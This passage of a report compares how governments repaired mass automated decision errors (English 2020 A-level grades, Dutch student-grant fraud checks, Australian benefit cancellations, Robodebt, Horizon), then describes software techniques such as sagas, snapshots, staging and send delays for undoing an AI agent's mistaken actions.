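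The hardship awards were the only part of the repair meant for such losses, and the average award of $4,131 would cover little of the cost of losing a home. Anyone whose first seizure came before March 2015 was ineligible, even if the seizure had led to an eviction. The legislature could have paid these people without waiting for a court, but according to House Democrats, it rejected several proposals to do so.

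## Exam grades, student grants and job-seeker payments: three smaller corrections

In August 2020, England's exams regulator withdrew nearly 280,000 lowered grades four days after issuing them. The Dutch state took more than a decade to refund students it had selected for fraud checks using a discriminatory risk profile. Australia's employment department took more than three years to start repaying 964 people after software unlawfully cancelled their benefits. The largest of these errors was the quickest to correct, so the number of victims alone does not explain why repair is slow.

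### How the English model lowered grades

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, considered the estimates too generous. Most university offers in England depend on A-levels, and the estimates would have raised the share of A*s, the top A-level grade, from under 8% in 2019 to about 14%.

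For classes of normal size, Ofqual set the estimated grades aside and kept only the ranking. Its model forecast the share of students at each school who should get each grade in a subject:

forecast share = past share + r × (N − P)

The past share is what the school's students achieved from 2017 to 2019. N is the share this year's students would be expected to achieve nationally, given their results in exams at 16, and P is the same figure for the school's past students. r is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could trace.

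Suppose 10% of a school's past students got an A in history, N is 25%, P is 20% and r is 1. The forecast is 15%, so three students in a class of 20 get an A. If the teachers estimated six As, the students they ranked fourth to sixth drop to a B, and their own work cannot change this. If N and P are equal and nobody at the school has recently got an A*, the best student cannot get one either.

The forecasts were unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' estimates where a school had about five entries or fewer, and a mixture of the two for classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, so they kept more of their generous estimates. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

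When students received their A-level results on 13 August, 39% of the grades were lower than the school's estimate, mostly by one grade. About 2% were higher.

### Withdrawing the grades

Ofqual had plenty of warning. MPs on the education committee raised the risk to disadvantaged students in July, and Scotland withdrew similar grades on 11 August, a week after issuing them. The English government first tried to keep the model but let students appeal based on their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. On 17 August Ofqual and the government gave every student the school's estimate or the model's grade, whichever was higher. Results for 16-year-olds, due three days later, followed the same rule, so those students never received a lowered grade.

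Ofqual could move this fast because its database already held a replacement for every grade, so nobody had to work out what each student deserved. The error was also unusually visible because hundreds of thousands of students learned their grades on the same morning, and many soon found out what their teachers had recommended.

The government's quick correction made the grades less accurate. About 38% of A-level grades were now A or A*, up from about 25% the year before. The correction also kept the differences between schools that had estimated cautiously and those that had estimated generously. A student at a cautious school had little recourse, because the rules did not allow appeals against a teacher's judgement. But students had already made plans around these grades, and keeping the model's results would have been unfair to more of them.

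### Why some university places were still lost

Restoring one student's grade takes nothing from anyone else, but university courses have a limited number of places. Between 13 and 17 August, universities rejected applicants whose grades fell short of their offers and gave some of the places to others. The universities could not fairly take those places back.

UCAS, the admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 applicants turned down by their first-choice university now met its conditions. The government removed its temporary cap on student numbers and then the limits on courses such as medicine. But medical schools also need teachers and hospital placements, and some universities had no room left and asked students to wait until 2021. This was the fastest repair in this comparison, but it still came after people had acted on the wrong decisions, including students who had settled for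 a different course.

### How the Dutch grant checks discriminated

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a higher grant. The Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays it, suspected that some recipients still lived with their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to choose which students to check, and inspectors visited their addresses to see whether they lived there. If the inspectors concluded that a student did not, DUO reclaimed the extra grant and added a fine.

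The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or had an address close to their parents'. It did not use ethnicity, but students with a migration background met these criteria more often. This is indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

An invented example shows how the effect can arise even if every inspector is right. Of 50,000 students with the higher grant, 10,000 have a migration background, and 3% of each group cheat. The profile selects 10% of the students with a migration background and 2% of the others. Inspectors catch 30 cheats among the 1,000 students they visit who have a migration background, and 24 among the 800 others they visit. Students with a migration background commit a fifth of the fraud but receive more than half of the fines.

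An individual student could not see this from a visit to her own room. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students whose lawyers had challenged these fines had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the profile that month and ordered an investigation. The accounting firm PwC carried it out and concluded in March 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. Dijkgraaf apologised on the government's behalf. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found the profile discriminatory and unlawful.

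### Refunding the students without applications

In November 2024 the government reserved €61 million to refund more than 10,000 current and former students, or about €6,000 each. They would get back both the reclaimed grant and the fine without having to apply. The only test was whether the state had penalised a student after the profile selected her, which DUO could check in its own records. The much slower benefits operation had to reconstruct what happened to each family.

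This approach probably refunded some students who had claimed the higher grant while living with their parents. To find them, inspectors would have had to reopen each file and establish where the student had lived up to 12 years earlier, using evidence the agency had gathered about people it had selected unlawfully. Reopening the files would also have left penalties in place for students with a migration background, while others who had cheated in the same way had never been checked.

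The refund still left people out. The data protection authority counted about 21,500 students whom DUO had checked using the profile between 2013 and 2022. Roughly half of them therefore had no penalty to recover, although DUO had singled them out in the same discriminatory way. A refund linked to the profile also excludes students whom DUO chose at random or after a tip-off, even if the inspector was wrong. Someone who left university because of the debt gets the money back years after it could have helped.

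### Australia's changed law and unchanged software

Australians who receive unemployment benefits usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other set tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, people collect demerits for failing to do so. After repeated failures they lose one week's benefit, then two weeks'. The next penalty is cancellation, after which they must reapply and go without payment for four weeks.

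Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" cancel the benefit at this last stage unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may". According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official now had to consider whether the person had an excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was an appropriate response. But the software still cancelled the benefit as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, so nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

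The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the rules, had not meant to change anything in practice. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that its policy staff had assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia, which operates the penalties, asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and called a discussion "critically important". DEWR replied that the change would only support existing processes, and no further objection followed.

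Later checks could not catch the mistake because they relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and Services Australia looked for decisions that did not comply with the law as the agency understood it. Either check could pass a system that worked as designed but broke the law.

The software also had ordinary faults. DEWR found two errors that kept people in the penalty stage for too long, and its fixes created a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In an independent review in June 2025, Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

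### From a legal warning to the first repayments

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it, and received a draft in March 2024. DEWR did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped immediately in September, but concluded that it should have acted once it had the draft. While DEWR waited, people who depended on the payments bore the risk of having them cancelled unlawfully.

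There were 985 of these cancellations in about 27 months. If they were spread evenly, around 350 came after the lawyers' first warning and about 130 after the draft advice. Pausing them would have cost the government little, since each cancellation saved it only four weeks of benefit.

DEWR did not announce the pause. It told the Ombudsman's office in November 2024 but did not explain the problem to Parliament until February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR first contacted those affected on 5 June 2025, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

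The people affected were among those least able to wait. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of the employment service's users. Of those affected, 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

### Who got their four weeks of benefit back

DEWR reviewed the 964 people's cases one by one and aimed to compensate only those whose benefits would have continued if an official had used the new discretion properly. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* explains that officials first checked existing records and repaid people if the original decision had ignored relevant information. They asked the others for more details, such as evidence of illness, family violence or unstable housing.

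By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended payments for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80. That averages about A$1,445, roughly four weeks of benefit, so the process had mostly returned the missing payments. Only 54 of the people DEWR had not recommended for payment had sent more information.

DEWR reasoned that the compensation scheme requires proof of actual loss, and that someone whose benefit an official would have cancelled anyway lost nothing through the error. This is a coherent legal argument, but the test is hard to apply. No official had exercised the discretion, and Parliament had not specified which circumstances should count, so reviewers had to guess what an official would have decided.

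The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the approach neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR had made the mistake and then waited, but it expected people to find evidence of their circumstances from up to three years earlier. Anyone with further losses, such as borrowing costs, had to make a separate claim. The first letters left out the date of the cancellation, and the final ones left out the amount the person would receive.

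DEWR's choice is harder to defend because the amount at stake was small. It had not recommended compensation for 313 people, and paying each of them the same average would have cost about A$450,000. Some of that money would have gone to people whom an official would have penalised anyway. But by paying everyone, DEWR could have finished the refunds sooner and used its reviewers for the people with further losses.

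### The invitation to more than 50,000 people

A separate fault affected far more people. If someone misses a requirement, the government can suspend their benefit and tell them how to "reconnect", for instance by contacting an employment adviser. If they do not reconnect within four weeks of that notice, it can cancel the benefit. The software counted the four weeks from the earlier notice about the missed requirement, which gave people two days too few. DEWR found the fault in September 2024 and paused these cancellations on the 24th.

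DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes compensation for this error from December 2020, and for people whose benefits DEWR may have cancelled without properly exercising discretion because they refused or lost a job. The government began sending invitations to claim in October 2026. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reported that the government had invited more than 50,000 people, but DEWR is sending the invitations in batches over several months, so this may be the planned total. Despite the headline, people qualify only if their benefits were cancelled, not just suspended.

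The invited group is much smaller than the group whose benefits the software cancelled. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counted more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in the year before the pause. At that rate there would have been about 300,000 between December 2020 and September 2024, close to a Guardian estimate cited in the Ombudsman's second report.

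DEWR is inviting the people it thinks most likely to have lost money. According to *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025), others might not have lost any, mainly because they had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another benefit. This is plausible for a large share of the cancellations, since many people who have started work have no reason to reconnect.

It also makes automatic payment less attractive here than for the 964. Suppose 50,000 people each lost A$1,000 when their benefits stopped, but the missing two days made a difference for only one in twenty. Paying everyone would cost A$50 million to compensate for A$2.5 million of loss caused by the error. The argument is weaker for people who had refused or lost a job, because the missing step in their cases was an official's judgement, and nobody can know what the official would have decided.

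The new process corrects several failings of the earlier one. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR admits that it was at fault and promises that people will not have to repeat information it already holds. People can claim further losses at the same time as the missing benefit. A written statement will usually be enough for the benefit itself and for up to A$250 of other losses. Larger claims need evidence, and distress counts only as part of a physical or psychiatric injury. DEWR aims to decide within 90 days.

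But DEWR, which at first repaid some people on its own initiative, now waits for everyone to claim. It emails the invitations years after the cancellation, and some people will have changed address or will mistake the message for a scam, as some British pensioners did with letters about missing credits. People without an invitation can also apply, but they first have to know that the software cancelled their benefit too early.

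### Resuming the penalties

On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling payments when people fail to reconnect within four weeks and suspending payments when people refuse a job. The penalties for repeated failures, including the cancellations that affected the 964, remain paused. Simon Duggan, DEWR's most senior official, said in August in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would stay paused until people were making the key decisions, probably in early 2027.

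This order makes some sense, because DEWR can test whether the software counts four weeks from the right date but not whether an official has properly considered someone's circumstances. But in 2022 Parliament required DEWR to adopt protections for people subject to its digital systems, such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. The department had only a draft when the penalties resumed, though it could have finished these rules during the two years when the cancellations were on hold.

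The Antipoverty Centre and other groups on DEWR's advisory panel objected that the department had not answered their questions and that its phone lines might not cope with more calls. A person who cannot get through may miss the deadline for reconnecting. DEWR says it has tested the system and trained employment advisers, but too little time has passed since October to see whether the changes work.

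### The time each correction took

The table measures each repair in three stages. For England, the last stage counts the return of the grades, because the government did not pay students compensation.

| Error | First harm to discovery | Discovery to stopping | Stopping to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| English A-level grades | Same day | 4 days | Days for grades; up to a year for some university places |
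| Dutch student grants | About 11 years | Less than a month | At least 17 months |
| Australian cancellations for repeated failures | Up to 17 months | Almost 10 months | 11 to 15 months |
| Australian cancellations for failing to reconnect | 3 years and 9 months | Less than a month | At least 25 months |

How quickly the errors were discovered depended mainly on whether the victims could see them. English students could compare their official grades with their schools' estimates. Dutch students would have needed to know whom else DUO was checking, and Australians would have needed to know the law and the software's rules. The authorities held all the records, but journalists uncovered the Dutch error and outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations for repeated failures. DEWR found the reconnection fault itself, but took almost four years.

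In all three cases, the government stopped by choice. The English government faced student protests and a university term starting within weeks. The Dutch minister acted after press reports. DEWR had received a confidential warning about a small group of people and faced no public pressure, and it took the longest to stop.

The last stage was quickest where officials did not have to work out what would have happened without the error. Ofqual replaced one recorded grade with another. The Dutch state decided to refund every penalty that resulted from the profile, but only after an audit and eight more months of deliberation. DEWR asked about each person's circumstances, and for the larger group it also spent two years identifying whom to invite. Asking this was reasonable for the people who had lost two days, but it delayed payment to the 964, most of whom eventually received about four weeks'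 benefit.

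## Which harms could be reversed, and why

In the seven cases, authorities could correct whatever existed as an entry in an official record, such as a payment, a debt, a grade or a conviction, sometimes after ten or twenty years. None of them is known to have returned a home or a business, and no payment could restore someone's health. The table gives one example for each harm and outcome, so it does not show how common each outcome was.

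| Harm | Put back | Paid for only | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken | Robodebt: refunds of repayments | Robodebt: the years without the money | Michigan: cases that people had appealed and lost, which the review skipped |
| Debts | Robodebt: cancelled demands | Netherlands: overdue private debts, which the state paid off | Michigan: bankruptcies of people who missed the deadline to sue |
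| Criminal record | Horizon: convictions that the courts and Parliament quashed | Horizon: time in prison | Horizon: 19 people whom the 2024 Act excluded |
| Home or business | No example found | Horizon: lost branches and earnings | Michigan: homes lost after seizures that began before March 2015 |
| Health and life | No example found | Robodebt: up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness | Horizon: 13 deaths that families linked to false shortfalls |
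| Family separation | Netherlands: some children went home after years in care | Netherlands: up to €10,000 a child, in care or not | Netherlands: children who turned 18 in care |
| Lost years and chances | England: university places still open after the grades changed | Netherlands: €500 for each half-year of distress | England: students who had already settled for another course |
| Reputation | Horizon: a public judgment clearing 39 people | Robodebt: distress at being treated as a cheat, if it followed from a financial loss | Horizon: Lee Castleton's daughter, bullied as a thief's child |

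Most of these harms appear in all three columns, sometimes within one country. The kind of harm limited what an authority could do, but the rules of each repair determined who benefited. Four features of the cases might explain the remaining differences: whether the records survived, whether the harm had reached other people, how long it lasted, and whether it affected someone's body or family.

### Surviving records

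Organisations with good records could refund people quickly. Services Australia knew who had paid a Robodebt and returned most of the money in under four months. The Post Office had no reliable figure for what each branch should have held, so most managers received a fixed sum instead of the amount they had lost.

Records did not ensure repayment in Michigan. The agency must have known what it had seized, but the class action still required claims with documents, and most eligible people got nothing. The Horizon convictions were reversed even though police, court and Post Office records disagreed. Parliament quashed them in a single day and left officials to work out whose they were. A legislature can cancel a legal status without knowing who holds it, but sending a refund requires knowing whom to pay.

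Missing records don't have to prevent payment either. The UK's Ministry of Defence destroyed most of its remaining police files on decriminalised sexual offences in 2010 and 2011, according to the National Audit Office's 2024 review. It now runs a scheme for veterans who suffered under the armed forces' former ban on homosexuality. The ministry accepts a veteran's account if it is more likely than not to be true and the ministry finds no evidence against it. The National Audit Office reported in April 2026 that the scheme had paid £36.4 million by January. So when records are lost, victims can usually receive compensation instead of restitution, and they get nothing only if the scheme also requires proof.

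### Harm that had reached other people

When an authority refunds money or cancels a debt, only the authority bears the loss. Returning a university place could mean taking it from another student, and returning a foster child to her family disrupts the life she now has. Whether a remedy would burden anyone besides the authority explains the outcomes for homes, families and lost chances better than the state of the records does.

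Harms involving a third party were hard to reverse mainly when someone innocent had built part of their life on the wrong decision. The Dutch government could undo many private debts because the creditors wanted only money. Judges had approved both the Dutch care placements and the Horizon convictions, but the UK Parliament could quash the convictions because no innocent person had come to depend on them. The care placements were harder to reverse because the children had formed ties with their foster families.

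### The passage of time

Some harms could be reversed even after long delays. The Dutch state decided to refund student grants and fines going back to 2012, and the UK's Horizon Act covers alleged offences from as early as 1996. In England, however, some students lost a university place after a delay of only four days.

The English case also comes close to a natural experiment. Universities had already acted on the 18-year-olds' results before the correction, but the same correction covered 16-year-olds before their results came out, so no college could turn them away because of a lowered grade.

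Delay therefore matters mostly because it gives other people time to act on the wrong decision. Meanwhile, agencies may delete files and children grow up. The National Audit Office pointed out in 2024 that delay can also create new victims, because relatives may become carers when a victim's health fails.

### Harm to body and family

No authority could reverse a death, and none restored anyone's health. This is the firmest pattern in the table, but it doesn't explain why nobody got back a lost home or branch. Family separation fits the pattern only partly, because some Dutch children did go home, though they had missed years with their parents.

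Authorities could have done more to help people recover. The National Audit Office found in 2024 that few British schemes had focused on access to health care or counselling, despite the psychological damage many claimants had suffered. Dutch councils will continue to support families until 2030, and this support can include care, according to *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, an October 2026 report by the public broadcaster NPO Radio 1.

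### The limits of seven cases

In the pattern that best fits the cases, authorities could restore something if they or a legislature controlled the record and no innocent person had come to rely on it. But seven cases cannot establish this pattern, because the four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways and seven cases cover at most seven of them. The features also tend to occur together, since a long delay makes it more likely that files are gone and that other people are involved.

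These seven cases probably make mass errors look easier to repair than they are. In each one, someone discovered the error and a government eventually acted on it, so errors that authorities never noticed or admitted are missing. All seven also happened in rich democracies with independent courts, a free press and a government that could pay. A private company that made a similar error might go bankrupt before it compensated its victims. Even the Post Office needed government money to pay its victims.

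Several repairs are unfinished, so some people in the last column may still receive something.

### Flat rates and the people they misjudge

Flat-rate payments saved time in the Horizon Shortfall Scheme. By January 2026, fixed-sum claims had taken 95 working days on average and full assessments 247, according to the National Audit Office. The slowest claim took 1,395 working days, or about five and a half years.

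The drawback of topping up awards to £75,000 is overpayment. If the early shortfall awards, which averaged about £8,000 or less, were correct, those managers received at least nine times their average loss. Overpayment can also cause political problems, as the Dutch government found after NRC's report.

A flat rate can underpay even people who choose it freely. Among people whose convictions the courts had quashed, 87% of the claims paid were for the fixed £600,000, while full assessments averaged about £1.41 million. People with the largest losses had the most reason to ask for an assessment, so those who took the fixed sum would probably have received less than £1.41 million. Still, some of them may have given up a lot of money to be finished with the process.

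### How exact individual assessment is

First offers to British claimants were often wrong, or at least negotiable, even though each claim was assessed individually, a slow process meant to be accurate. In the scheme for managers who had sued the Post Office, 184 of the 425 settled claims (43%) settled only after the claimant challenged an offer. Groups representing claimants told the National Audit Office that some successful challenges in the shortfall scheme produced ten times the original sum.

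Legal help also seems to matter a great deal. In testimony to the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who examine public spending, Shaila Pal, who directs a legal clinic at King's College London, cited evidence that awards of around £11,000 without a lawyer could rise to around £80,000 with one (*Government compensation schemes*, 2026). The gap probably overstates the effect, because lawyers may take on stronger cases and claimants are more likely to challenge bad offers. Even so, awards may partly reflect how much help claimants had.

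Even a flawed individual assessment can be more accurate than a flat rate, though it is slower and costs more to run. In the earlier example of an invented welfare agency, 8,000 people lost £500 each and 2,000 lost £8,000 each. A flat £2,000 overpays the first group by £12 million and underpays the second by £12 million. If individual assessment gave half the people in each group only half of what they lost, and everyone else the full amount, it would underpay by £5 million in total and overpay nobody.

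The worst result for a claimant is a long assessment that ends with no money. In the Windrush scheme, 5,203 of the 9,224 claims concluded by January 2026 (56%) ended without payment. The Home Office says many of these applicants had lost nothing or suffered harm that the scheme does not cover, while the commissioner who represents Windrush victims believes the refusals are damaging trust. The commissioner plans to review a sample of the refusals, which should help show who is right.

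### What claiming does to claimants

The Committee of Public Accounts surveyed 572 people with experience of British compensation schemes. Of these, 76% found the process distressing or retraumatising, 63% found it extremely difficult, and 53% thought the required evidence was unreasonable or too hard to obtain. One claimant in their seventies described night terrors that came back while the application was pending, with "years of work undone."

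Organisations that support claimants distributed the survey, so it probably overrepresented people who had needed help. Most respondents had applied to the Infected Blood Compensation Scheme, which pays NHS patients infected by contaminated blood, and their families. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how common distress is among Horizon or Windrush claimants. The survey also did not compare fixed sums with full assessment.

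Set amounts do not seem to be enough to protect people from distress. The government based the infected blood scheme on a tariff, with extra awards for those who could provide more evidence. Respondents complained mostly about delay, lack of information, and having to find documents that public bodies already held. Distress can also prolong a claim. The Home Office and the business department told MPs that many of the longest cases were slow because claimants had asked to pause them.

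The Dutch experience suggests that individual attention is not itself the problem. Most parents who made a choice preferred telling their story to the foundation SGH over using the faster online portal. SGH presumes causation, so parents can be heard without having to prove what caused the harm.

Many claimants also object to dealing with the organisation that harmed them. The business department now thinks it was a mistake to let the Post Office run the shortfall scheme, whereas the Home Office believes the body responsible for the harm should provide the remedy. Of the seven British schemes the auditors examined, only the infected blood scheme has an independent administrator. Most of the survey's unhappy respondents came from that scheme, so independence alone doesn't create trust. Kate Burt, who heads a charity for people with bleeding disorders, told the MPs that the government had designed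 the scheme without involving victims.

The National Audit Office recommended in 2024 that the government set up a centre of expertise on compensation by the end of that year. There was still no dedicated team in April 2026, and the promised statement on a permanent compensation body had not appeared when the MPs reported in September.

### Whom applications and deadlines miss

Take-up varied widely between schemes that required people to act.

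| Scheme | How people could claim | Share who claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon managers who had sued | Officials knew every name; the government paid for lawyers | 99% |
| Horizon convictions quashed in 2024 | Officials traced people and wrote to them | 67% by January 2026 |
| Michigan class action | Claim form with documents | 39% |
| Second Robodebt settlement | Registration before a deadline | 34% |
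| Missing pension credits for British parents | Letter inviting an application | About 6% |

The figures are not fully comparable, because officials had to estimate how many people were eligible for two of the schemes, and the convictions scheme is still open. But the difference between 99% and 6% is too large for these problems to explain. Claimants did best when officials knew who they were and someone helped them to apply.

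Short deadlines would have excluded most Horizon and Windrush claimants. The Horizon shortfall scheme was originally going to accept claims for six months. It received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 11,565 after that, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 30 April 2026*. More than 70% of Windrush claims came after the original closing date.

The size of the award also affects how many people claim. New Windrush claims fell from about 200 a month to fewer than 50 in the scheme's first year, partly because people thought the payments were too low to be worth the effort. Claims rose substantially after the Home Office increased some awards in December 2020.

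Only a small proportion of eligible members of the British Steel pension scheme had sought compensation. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, therefore required firms to identify the customers who might be owed money. Under this "opt-out" approach, customers do not have to apply. The organisation that has the files does the work instead, but the results depend on the quality of those files.

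### Final settlements and later evidence

Important evidence may appear after victims have given up their claims in a final settlement, as happened with Robodebt. A final settlement can also shut people out of a scheme that opens later, as it did with the Horizon managers who had sued. Both groups received much more, but only after appealing or campaigning.

Victims also benefit from finality. Palmen told NPO Radio 1 that Dutch parents feel their lives have been on hold for years and badly want closure. A settlement that either side could always reopen would make closure harder to reach.

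Interim payments reduce the pressure on claimants to settle early. The scheme for people with quashed Horizon convictions pays £200,000 when it accepts someone, and another £250,000 if the person chooses a full assessment. The Home Office avoids overpaying by setting its interim payment at the minimum Windrush award. But a review of the British armed forces' compensation scheme raised concerns that an authority could use interim payments to delay paying the full amount.

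Settlements could also stay final unless the authority had withheld relevant evidence. This rule might have let claimants reopen the first Robodebt settlement without a long appeal, and it would give officials a reason to disclose damaging documents before they negotiate. Courts would still have to decide what counted as withholding.

### The cost of repair against the sums taken

Repair usually cost more than the authorities had wrongly taken or withheld.

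| Case | Wrongly taken or withheld | Repair cost | Cost per unit taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A$751m | About A$1.4bn | 1.9 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | At most about €1.4bn | Budget of nearly €12bn | At least 8 |
| Horizon | Unknown | £1.8bn forecast | Unknown |
| Michigan | $20.8m | $40.8m | 2.0 |
| Dutch student grants | About €61m | €61m reserved | 1.0 |
| Australian cancellations for repeated failures | About A$1.4m | A$0.9m | 0.6 |

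The repair costs include refunds and compensation. The Robodebt and Michigan figures also include some legal or administrative costs, and the Dutch childcare figure covers the whole operation, including debt relief, payments to children and the agency's staffing costs. England is left out because its government paid students no compensation.

The estimate of how much childcare benefit the Dutch tax authority wrongly withheld or reclaimed is based on the compensation formula, which adds 25% to that amount. Basic compensation came to €1.7 billion, and dividing that by 1.25 gives €1.36 billion. The real sum must be lower, because the €1.7 billion also includes payments for distress and top-ups to the €30,000 minimum. For Horizon, nobody can add up the false shortfalls because they can't be reliably separated from the real ones.

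The ratios change if repair spending is compared with what the authorities demanded instead of what they collected. The Australian government spent about 80 cents on repair for every dollar it had claimed in invalid debts. That comparison makes the government look better than it should, because cancelling debts it had never collected cost almost nothing. The total Michigan demanded is not known.

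A low ratio can mean that a repair was efficient or that it left people out. The Dutch childcare operation cost so much partly because it paid for lost homes, cleared other debts and supported children. Robodebt's refunds covered none of that, and most people entitled to register for the second settlement did not. The cheapest repair in the table, for the Australian cancellations, cost less than the government had withheld because the employment department decided not to pay about a third of the people affected.

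## How software can undo what an AI agent has done

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software or the physical world over many steps, with little supervision. It can edit files, spend money, fill in forms and write to people. Researchers are now adapting techniques that engineers used to reverse some computer actions long before such agents existed. Software can restore a saved state, try a change on a copy first, wait before an action takes effect, or take a second action that offsets the first.

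These techniques need roughly the same conditions as repair did in the seven cases. Whoever undoes the mistake must control the record, and no outsider can be relying on the mistake. These conditions usually hold when an agent edits a private file, but often don't when it deals with other people.

### Compensating actions

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. To stop other users from seeing half-finished work, the database usually locks the data until the transaction ends. Locking does little harm in a bank transfer that takes milliseconds, but a transaction that runs for hours keeps other users waiting for the data.

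*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction that offsets it. If a later step fails, the database runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. Because other users can see and act on the intermediate results, compensation can offset a completed step but not erase it.

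Suppose a charity asks an agent to arrange a workshop on 14 May, and the agent books a hotel meeting room for 14 March. It pays the hotel £400 and emails that date to 12 guests. The charity notices the mistake the next day.

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved the room | Cancel the reservation | Nothing, if the hotel allows free cancellation |
| Paid £400 | Ask for a refund | A £20 fee |
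| Emailed 12 guests | Send a correction | One guest has already bought an £80 train ticket |

The software works backwards, so it corrects the email first. This order makes sense because the correction stops other guests from buying tickets, and the hotel may need a live reservation to find the payment. At the end the charity is £20 short and the guest may be £80 short. The refund is restitution, but the ticket is a consequential loss, and the saga has no step for it because the software had no record of it.

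Compensating actions can also fail. If the refund request gets no reply, the software cannot detect whether the hotel received it, and a second request might produce a second refund. Programmers usually deal with this by giving each request a unique number, so the recipient can ignore duplicates.

The example also shows why the order of the original steps matters. The email is the only step that can't really be undone, so the agent should send it last, after someone has checked the booking.

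### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes two states to restore after an agent has acted, which are the agent's context (the text it works from) and the state of the world it has changed. Software can always roll back the context by cutting the text off at an earlier point. It can only partly undo the agent's changes to the world, and it cannot recover the time and computing the agent has used.

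Restoring only the agent's context or only its environment can do new damage. If the software returns the workshop agent's context to the moment before it paid the hotel, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites ACRFence, a system that guards against this by recording irreversible effects and using the record to limit what a restored agent can repeat. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt to keep the agent from repeating its mistake.

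A rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent and then a colleague had edited. In all eight tests, restoring the snapshot brought back the original file and erased the colleague's changes.

They also tried two more careful procedures. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent, so in these eight tests it did nothing and left the file for a person to sort out. The other was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. In all four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. It stopped when the edits were on the same line.

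Undo commands can even remove the wrong thing. In a test with Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, a colleague saved a new version after the agent's. The standard undo command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. Waghmare and Sufi chose these small, artificial tests to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in practice.

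### Working on a copy, or waiting

An agent can avoid much of this by working on a copy, a practice called staging. The software applies the agent's changes to the original only after a person or an automatic test has compared the two versions. If the comparison looks wrong, someone deletes the copy. Programmers already work this way, which is one reason agents can do so much programming with fairly little risk.

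Staging is less useful for actions that involve someone else. The charity can draft its booking request on a copy of its own system, but the copy doesn't contain the hotel, its cancellation terms or the guests. A test payment shows that the request is in the right format, but somebody still has to notice that the workshop is in the wrong month.

A delay gives the charity time to notice a mistake. After the agent writes an email, the software holds it in a queue for an hour or a day, and the charity can cancel it before it is sent. Some email programs already have an "undo send" button that works this way for a few seconds.

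Holding an agent's messages longer before they are sent gives staff more time to catch mistakes, but it also delays the correct messages. For example, if an agent writes 1,000 emails a day and ten are wrong, staff who check the queue might catch six of those within an hour and nine within a day. Extending the hold from an hour to a day would then stop three more wrong emails and make 990 correct ones arrive 23 hours later. It makes sense to hold only the messages that would do real damage if they were wrong.

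A delay only works if someone uses it, and many of the people whom Michigan accused of fraud never saw its questionnaire in time.

### Undo systems built for agents

Several research systems apply sagas to agents based on large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that writes a compensating action for each step while planning the task. If the task fails, SagaLLM runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

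In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the software sits between the agent and its tools, which are the programs it can call to do things such as book a room. It works in four steps:

1. Before each call, it writes the tool and its inputs into a log and marks the entry as pending.
2. It runs the tool, then marks the entry as completed or failed.
3. It looks for errors. Some come from the agent's platform, and others are errors of meaning that it finds with instructions the user has written.
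4. If it finds an error, it goes through the log, looks up the compensating action for each call, fills in details such as the booking number, and runs it.

The third step matters most in the workshop case. The hotel accepted the booking for March, so no tool reported an error. The software would catch the mistake only if the charity had written an instruction to compare the booking date with the request.

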